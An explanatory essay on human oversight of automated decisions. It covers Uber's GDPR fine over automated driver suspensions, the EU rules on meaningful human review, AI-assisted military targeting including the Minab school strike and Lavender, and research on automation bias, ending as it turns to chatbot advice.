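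Uber disputes the most serious finding, saying that it never automated permanent account closures and that a person reviewed them. It also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said that the authority had examined policies "that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber's current process includes human review and a chance to appeal.

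Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that it closed 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. If a person reviewed those 126 closures, the ban would not cover them, but the fraud suspensions would still violate it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the authority has not published a count of the drivers affected.

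The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion worldwide in 2025. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber, and this fine is about 1.85% of turnover. Uber has appealed and no court has given a final ruling, so the sum may well change. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. Separately, the Swiss group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

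Uber had already lost a related case in which it did point to human reviewers. Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud and their accounts were closed. Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that, for three of the drivers, the court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. In a separate case in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

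### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a general prohibition, so a driver doesn't have to object before it applies. The ban covers only decisions that meet every condition in the first column of this table.

| Condition in Article 22(1) | Meaning | A driver suspended for suspected fraud |
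|---|---|---|
| There is a decision | An act that settles how someone is treated, which can include producing a score | The software blocks the account |
| It rests solely on automated processing | No person plays a meaningful part before it takes effect | No employee looks at the supposed detour first |
| It has legal effects, or affects the person in a similarly significant way | It changes the person's rights, or has a comparable impact, such as a refusal of credit | The driver can't earn money through Uber |

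The last condition leaves room for argument about short suspensions. A driver who earns €150 a day loses very little from a ten-minute block, but a ten-day block costs €1,500 and could mean missing the rent. Article 22 sets no threshold in hours or euros. Uber's point that most suspensions were brief is therefore relevant, though a driver whose account has just stopped working cannot know how long the block will last.

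Article 22(2) still allows a company to make such decisions automatically if they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

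A platform's best chance is to argue that the automated decision was "necessary". Uber could argue that it handles too many trips for staff to examine every suspicious one before acting, and that a dishonest driver could keep overcharging passengers in the meantime. But a disputed fare is usually a small sum that the company can refund later, which weakens the case for blocking the driver before staff review the trip. According to *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by the compliance vendor Kaamel, the authority's announcement does not reveal whether Uber relied on any of these exceptions.

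The timing of human involvement matters too. Suppose software suspends a driver at noon on Friday and an employee lifts the suspension on Monday morning. Despite the correction, the driver has still lost a weekend's work to a solely automated decision. If the software had instead alerted an employee, who looked into the trip and then suspended the account, Article 22 would not have applied. The driver would also not have had the specific right to contest the decision that comes with some of the article's exceptions. Companies therefore have a reason to include a person in the process even if that person does very little, and courts have had to decide how much human involvement is enough to keep a decision outside Article 22.

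### When a score counts as the decision

Companies often split a decision, with one calculating a score and another acting on it. In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on whether the company that calculates the score can avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to the other.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain, it disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

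The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe applicants no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

Under this reading, a decision is not necessarily human just because a bank employee clicks "refuse". Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other scoring cases. PPC Land lists a September 2025 Austrian ruling that certain automated credit scores were unlawful, and an August 2026 Berlin judgment against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

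The judgment gives no figure for how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. But a high rate of agreement does not show how much the score influenced the decisions, and the same is true when Spanish police accept VioGén's risk levels. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with a low score. If its staff study each applicant's income and debts and would have refused 93 of them without seeing the score, the score made little difference. If they would have refused only 50, the score decided the outcome for about 45 people. To distinguish these cases, a court would have to find out what the staff looked at and what they do when other evidence contradicts the score.

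A separate EU directive covers police risk scores and similarly restricts solely automated decisions. It lets national law authorise such decisions, as long as the person affected can at least obtain human intervention.

### What makes involvement meaningful

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot escape Article 22 by having someone routinely approve the software's output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority consulted in March 2025 on a draft that would also require reviewers to use their authority to overrule the algorithm when a case warrants it.

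A reviewer's authority achieves little if the reviewer sees only the data the software used. An Australian tribunal criticised human reviewers who had looked only at a rating. Such a reviewer can confirm that 4.4 is lower than 4.5, but a computer already does that. A person adds something by reading the complaints behind the rating, and might find, for example, that most of the low ratings came from passengers whom the driver had asked to put out a cigarette.

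Time limits what a reviewer can find out. Someone who must clear 400 suspensions in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. That is enough to check that the software applied its rule, but not to compare a route with that day's road closures or to phone the driver. A reviewer with enough time may still be afraid to disagree, like the case managers at naviHealth whose employer measured them against a forecast. An auditor who checks only whether the reviewer had permission to override the software would miss both problems.

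These are largely the conditions for effective control. The GDPR doesn't list them, so regulators and courts have had to work them out case by case. Two later laws are more detailed.

### The AI Act and awareness of automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used to assess borrowers or to manage and dismiss workers. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

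- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Another article requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight studies, but separate checks are a better design than two people looking at the same screen together, because the second person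 can't follow the first.

None of this is binding on high-risk systems yet. Most of the duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the amendment as in force since July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

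The Act would also not cover some of the software that Article 22 covers. Software that applies a fixed rule written by a person, such as "close any account that stays below 4.5 for 30 days", may not count as AI. Closing an account under that rule can still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR, which applies regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act's clause on automation bias for placing the duty mainly on providers, although the bias also depends on workplace conditions, such as workload, that the deployer controls. They also question whether a law should require only awareness of the bias rather than regulate the bias itself. The flight studies support their doubt, since teaching students about automation bias reduced one kind of error and left the other unchanged.

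Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that such a duty is hard to enforce. A reviewer who upheld a wrongful suspension may have deferred to the software, or may have been rushed, lacked the evidence or made the same mistake independently. To prove bias, a driver would have to show what the reviewer would have decided without the software's output.

A controlled test can show this for a group. Suppose reviewers examine the files of 100 innocent drivers. They wrongly close 10 accounts without a recommendation and 30 when the software mistakenly recommends closure. The recommendation accounts for 20 of those 30 wrongful closures, or two-thirds, but nobody can tell which 20. A court that accepted this evidence could find that the software probably caused the mistake in any one driver's case. But the driver could not run such a test, because only the company has the files and the reviewers. Laux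 and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers to account. Regulators could then ask whether a company had followed good practice, which is easier to prove than what went on in a reviewer's mind.

### The Platform Work Directive

Uber drivers should get stronger protection from the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024 for people who find work through digital platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a platform could not suspend someone automatically over a suspicious detour and review the case later. The article covers self-employed drivers as well as employees, and it has no exception for contractual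 necessity or consent.

Article 10 also requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing their job. Rules that only require a qualified person to sign off do not include this protection.

Under Article 11, a platform must give written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect. A worker can ask for a review, and the platform should in principle give a precise, substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, offer compensation.

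The requirement adds staffing costs, which large platforms can afford more easily than small ones. If a thief takes over a driver's account at three in the morning, a platform that can't block it automatically needs someone on duty who can. A short delay does more harm in an account theft than in a dispute over a detour, which is a reason to let a reviewer act on limited evidence in an emergency and look again the next day.

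A driver's protection also depends on whether the national parliament has put the directive into law. A directive generally does not let one private party sue another directly, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline can't simply rely on Article 10 against Uber. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the European Commission can take a late government to court, but that takes years. In the meantime, the driver can still rely on Article 22. A warehouse worker whose employer uses software to decide on dismissals can also rely on Article 22, but not on the directive, which applies only to platforms.

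### A proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The conditions would be much the same as today's exceptions, but a company that relied on a contract could treat automation as necessary even if a person could have made the decision.

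Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed rules to four earlier workplace cases, including the Amsterdam ones. Turki reports that they concluded that change would have strengthened Uber's position on automated suspensions, because the company could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contract with drivers. They also warned that a separate change would let employers resist workers' requests for personal data to use as evidence in employment disputes. The drivers in Amsterdam had used such requests to learn how Uber's systems affected them.

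The Commission says the package would simplify the rules and could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. A clearer rule could help companies that are unsure whether Article 22 allows them to automate harmless contract decisions. The proposal would also keep the right to ask for human intervention after a decision based on a contract. But a driver who gets a human hearing only after a suspension has already lost income, and a driver who can't get the data may be unable to show what went wrong.

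EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change had lost support among governments by the spring. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped it. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the two must then agree on a text with the Commission. Article 22 remains unchanged until they do.

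### Whether review corrects errors

A person who can override a computer can fix its mistakes but can also reverse its correct decisions. Suppose software suspends 1,000 drivers, and reviewers lift 60% of the wrong suspensions but also 4% of the justified ones. Whether the reviewers correct more errors than they introduce depends on how many of the suspensions were wrong.

| Per 1,000 suspensions | Accurate software | Less accurate software |
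|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions before review | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong suspensions that reviewers lift | 30 | 120 |
| Wrong suspensions that remain | 20 | 80 |
| Justified suspensions that reviewers lift | 38 | 32 |
| Total errors after review | 58 | 112 |

Review nearly halves the errors of the less accurate software, but adds eight errors to the 50 that the accurate software made. In general, if *q* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct and *f* the share of correct outputs that they reverse, review reduces the number of errors only if

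q × c > (1 − q) × f

This condition becomes harder to meet as the software improves. If 1% of suspensions were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of those, they would have to reverse fewer than about one in 165 of the justified suspensions to meet it.

Experiments suggest that this is a real problem. In one, summarised by a University of Oxford law blog, human oversight increased uptake of an algorithm but reduced accuracy. The increased uptake fits Dietvorst's finding that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can adjust it. Oversight could therefore make people trust a system more while making its decisions worse.

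The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at a task and to make the result worse when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so there are probably now more tasks where adding a person makes the result worse.

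These results are a strong argument against assuming that any reviewer is better than none, but a weaker one against reviewing Uber's suspensions. Counting errors gives every mistake equal weight, but suspending an honest driver may do far more harm than letting a dishonest one overcharge a few passengers. If a wrongful suspension is five times as bad, review reduces the harm in the first column of the table from 250 units to 138, even though it increases the number of mistakes.

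Most experiments also give the person the same information as the computer, or only a little more, whereas a reviewer at a platform can ask the driver what happened. Suppose the software suspends someone for driving three kilometres further than the shortest route, and the driver has a photograph showing that the police had closed the road. The software could not have taken the closure into account without the photograph, and a reviewer who never contacts the driver won't learn of it either. The chance to hear from drivers is therefore one of the best reasons to expect human review to improve accuracy, and the Amsterdam court criticised Uber for failing to hear them.

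### The objection that oversight excuses bad systems

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that, according to research, people cannot do reliably. He argues that such rules legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms that governments should not be using, because the rules promise that a person will catch the mistakes. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff, which is similar to what Elish described in cockpits.

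Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that purpose at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it. This is a better test than asking whether a person signed the decision, because it could stop a bad system before it harms anyone.

Green's test would not replace the rule that Uber broke. Even a system that passed it would sometimes suspend the wrong driver, and that driver needs someone with the power to reverse the suspension. Uber's drivers had the opposite problem from the one Green describes, because no one reviewed the software's decisions. His objection applies more to a company that responds to such a fine by hiring people to approve 400 suspensions a day. That company would formally have human involvement, but its drivers might be no better off.

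### Making review work

Most responses to this evidence accept that ordinary review is weak and try to improve it. Training is the obvious first step, but it probably needs to be more than a lecture on automation bias. Reviewers need to know which errors the software tends to make, such as mistaking road closures for fraud. They also need to learn afterwards whether they decided correctly, because otherwise they may wrongly uphold suspensions for years without ever finding out.

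Reviewers can also make a first judgment before they see the software's, as Agudo recommends. Agudo and colleagues tested that order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), where participants in two experiments judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Incorrect advice from a supposed AI system made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, reported similar results from 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that pushed people to think for themselves, for example by making them choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that asks its staff which interface they prefer may pick a worse one.

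A blind first judgment is harder to arrange at Uber than in a laboratory. If reviewers see only drivers whom the software has flagged, they know about the flag before they open the file. The company could mix in the files of unflagged drivers without marking which were which. That takes staff time, but doing it for a random tenth of the files would show how often reviewers agree with the software when they don't know whether it flagged the driver.

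Test cases with known errors would be as useful here as for a school's gun alerts. Airports already use them in software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and then shows screeners whether they caught them. This helps because people are worse at finding things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later work, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

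If software is right 99% of the time, its reviewers face the same difficulty. A platform could add invented files to the real ones, in which the software recommends suspension but the evidence plainly clears the driver. With 100 such files, it could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share of errors the reviewers catch. It should also include files in which suspension is justified, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting every suspension. The files should be as difficult as real ones, because obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are.

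All of these remedies improve the work of the person at the screen. An argument made in 2026 is that oversight itself centres on operators and neglects the people affected by their decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act fits that description, because every ability it lists belongs to the overseer. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but only afterwards. The Platform Work Directive does more for affected workers because it requires prompt reasons and a reply to their objections, though it too leaves the worker to ask for the review.

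People can use a right to object only if they know they have it. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system decides about them. A platform could help drivers who do not know this by sending every driver the evidence and asking for an explanation before suspending the account, unless waiting would put someone in danger.

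## Military software that proposes targets

When an air force wrongly marks a building as a target, someone has to notice the mistake before the strike, because the people inside cannot appeal, as Uber drivers can after the company's software suspends them. The EU's AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

A targeting support system combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets, which people then approve or reject. The United States relied on one, the Maven Smart System, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That morning, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a school, and officials still disagree about whether the software was partly to blame.

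### From sensor data to an approved strike

The data company Palantir builds Maven, which grew out of a project that the Pentagon founded in 2017, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Pentagon used it in Iran both to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports. In general, such a system works like this:

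1. The software brings together satellite images, other sensor data, intelligence reports and existing target records.
2. It proposes targets. Some are objects it has just recognised in an image, such as a missile launcher. Others are sites that analysts entered in a database years earlier.
3. It ranks the proposals and suggests a unit and a weapon for each.
4. Officers check the proposals, and someone with the authority to order an attack approves or rejects them.

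Each proposal is a flag, and the harm from a wrong one falls on whoever is at the site.

The main attraction is speed. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Before the war, an American army corps used it with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

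Air Force Times cites data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Image recognition has improved since then, but better recognition does not help if the database is wrong about what a building is used for.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, puts the death toll at 157 or more, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. The school had begun sending children home because of the war, but many parents had not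 yet arrived.

Physical evidence shows part of what went wrong. The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Missile fragments matched the Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to operate in this war, according to Just Security. The American government has not formally accepted responsibility, but an official told reporters in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026).

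The reasons the school was on a target list are less certain, because they come from anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry:

- **Old intelligence.** The main database still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but the note never reached that database, The Decoder reports.
- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that Maven's users had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
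- **Over-reliance on AI.** Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to notice that the intelligence on Minab was out of date. It did not. This comes from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in a partisan newsletter, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

The second and third accounts seem to conflict, because staff who relied on Maven to flag old intelligence would be unlikely to ignore its warnings about it. Both could be true if the warnings were general ones about the age of many records and staff expected a specific one about this building.

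Officials also disagree about how much the AI mattered. In March, some told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a common human one. Semafor's sources also blamed people. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that by September, officials familiar with the inquiry were including heavy reliance on AI among the causes. People had failed to update the record, but it is unclear whether someone would have noticed the outdated record in the hours the software saved.

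Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This fairly describes who owned the data, but if Central Command's staff believed that Maven would find such deficiencies, either Palantir or the military had failed to make Maven's limits clear.

Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times, however, reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

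The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. The Pentagon had not released any findings by 26 November.

### What 42 targets an hour means

A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. This is the rate of strikes, and it does not show how long anyone spent deciding on each target. If *n* people each spend *h* hours reviewing *N* targets, and *k* of them must look at each one, the average time per review is

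t = (n × h) / (N × k)

The figures below are invented, except for the 1,000 targets.

| Reviewers | Hours each spends | Reviews per target | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| 200 | 12 | 3 | 48 minutes |
| 20 | 240, over the month before | 3 | 96 minutes |

The last row matters because much of the work happens before a war. Specialists designate buildings as targets years in advance, with layers of oversight, a former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, but a building might not be reviewed again until commanders consider striking it. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials also reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, which left less time to vet them.

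Someone needed to compare a recent satellite image of the site with an old one shortly before the strike. Without that comparison, Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A long average review time would not have saved the school if reviewers had spent that time years earlier, since even a week of study in 2012 could not have revealed a school that opened later.

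Striking more targets also leads to more mistaken strikes, even if the error rate stays the same. If 1% of the records in a target database are wrong and review catches none of them, a campaign against 100 targets would hit one wrong site on average, and a campaign against 1,000 would hit ten. The number of targets struck in Iran had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month. An army that uses software to strike more targets has to reduce its error rate by the same factor to keep the number of mistakes constant.

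### Lavender and the claim of 20 seconds

Israel's Lavender system marked people as potential targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender used surveillance data to score how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the people it marked had been marked by mistake.

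If 10% of the 37,000 marks were wrong, the software marked about 3,700 people by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught only the women among them. It would not have helped a man who shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

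Kahn and colleagues, citing a later investigation by The Washington Post, think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. This would change who was responsible, but it would not make the strikes safer. Suppose commanders allow attacks on anyone the system scores at 80% or higher. Among 1,000 people with a score of exactly 80%, 200 would be wrongly marked as targets if the score is accurate. A reviewer with an hour for each person could find many of those 200, but only by applying a stricter standard than the commanders had set.

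If the 20-second claim is right, the short review was a choice, because the number of people alone did not make it necessary. Spending five minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 3,100 hours, which 20 analysts could complete in less than three weeks by working eight hours a day. Even five minutes may be too little to decide whether someone may be killed.

### Military cadets and wrong advice

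Kahn and colleagues tested how often future officers follow a wrong recommendation. They ran an online experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten scenarios with a limit of ten or seven seconds. They answered first on their own. In most scenarios they then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice:

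- whether it came from an AI or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing
- whether the advice was right or wrong.

The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier scenarios, where participants could check the answer themselves. Since there were only two answers, anyone who switched to match wrong advice had been right at first.

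| AI advice, easier scenarios | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Correct answers changed to wrong ones | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Answers kept despite correct advice, as the study counts them | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The third row is the most useful, because nobody can be misled by correct advice. It also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Practice scores matter because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets.

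Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that cadets rejected good advice as often as the public did. But that row probably includes many people who were already right and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier scenarios each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it does not seem to exclude trials in which the advice agreed with the participant.

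Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and cared little whether it was a human or an AI. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in real life, but in the experiment these advisers were wrong as often as the others, so the description swayed cadets without helping them. An army that overstates how thoroughly it has tested a system could mislead even well-trained officers.

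The cadets' results are encouraging, but the study cannot show that training produced them, because the academy also selects its students. The study also measured only errors of commission, whereas Central Command's staff made an error of omission if they expected Maven to point out old intelligence.

### The argument that a human decides

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Like Amodei's similar remark, this is meant to reassure. The software cannot order an attack, so a person who can weigh the law and the circumstances can reject a wrong proposal, and can be held responsible for a strike.

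He is probably right about the final decision, but that shows only that the person had nominal control. Whether they also had effective control depends first on what they could see. An officer who had only the old record would not have shown automation bias by approving the strike. The officials who reportedly ignored warnings had evidence against the record, or at least a reason to look for it.

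The next condition is time, and in Minab the time pressure came from the attackers' own plan. A pilot must obey a collision warning within seconds because another aircraft is approaching, whereas the building in Minab had stood for years. Commanders had a reason to strike quickly on the first day, before Iran could move its missiles and leaders. That reason is much weaker for a building, which cannot be moved and could have been left until someone had checked it. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) notes, and waiting a day for a new image would often be feasible.

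Reviewers also need colleagues who can recognize risks to civilians. According to Erfan, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. It is not publicly known whether officers could hold back a target without damaging their careers.

If these reports are right, the person who approved the strike had little effective control, while the leaders who set the pace and cut the staff had a good deal of it. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The officer who approves a strike does not choose that goal. Saying that "a human" decided also makes it harder to trace the strike to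 the people who could have prevented it, and philosophers treat being able to do so as one of the conditions for meaningful control.

### How software could reduce errors

People made terrible targeting mistakes long before AI. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If the crew had accepted it, everyone on the flight would have lived.

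Software could also have helped at Minab by comparing satellite images from different years or matching the site's location with the school's public website. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine intelligence and point out inconsistencies. Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

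The benefit could be large. If ten of 1,000 targets were wrong, and a program flagged eight of them along with 10% of the 990 valid ones, people would have to investigate 107 targets. At half an hour each, that would take about 54 hours, compared with 500 hours to investigate them all. The program would make this check feasible even in a fast campaign.

Two wrong targets would remain, and reviewers might check them less carefully than before because the program had not flagged them as doubtful. Skitka's students similarly missed events when their computer did not alert them. An army could limit this risk by having people investigate a random sample of the unflagged targets. It should also block strikes on flagged targets until someone has resolved the doubt, since people in a hurry may click past a warning that does not stop the strike.

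Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. A military that investigates only strikes that make the news will learn about mistaken strikes on schools but not those on ordinary houses. Reviewing a random sample of struck sites would show how often its records were wrong, and whether the software was making such errors more or less frequent.

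## Chatbots that advise people and agents that give them tasks

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner has no orders to follow and can take as long as they like, unlike an officer reviewing one of Maven's targets, who works under orders and often under time pressure. No institution penalises people for ignoring a chatbot, so its advice is guidance, and the user nominally has full control.

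Chatbots also differ from the older systems in that the user starts the exchange, often because they are already unsure what to do. A collision warning system deals with one kind of event, whereas a chatbot will answer questions on almost any subject and may be excellent on one and poor on the next. A risk level of "low" comes with no explanation, but a chatbot gives reasons, and it can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

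### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of forming one's own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as an accountant does with a calculator.

Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used seven short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

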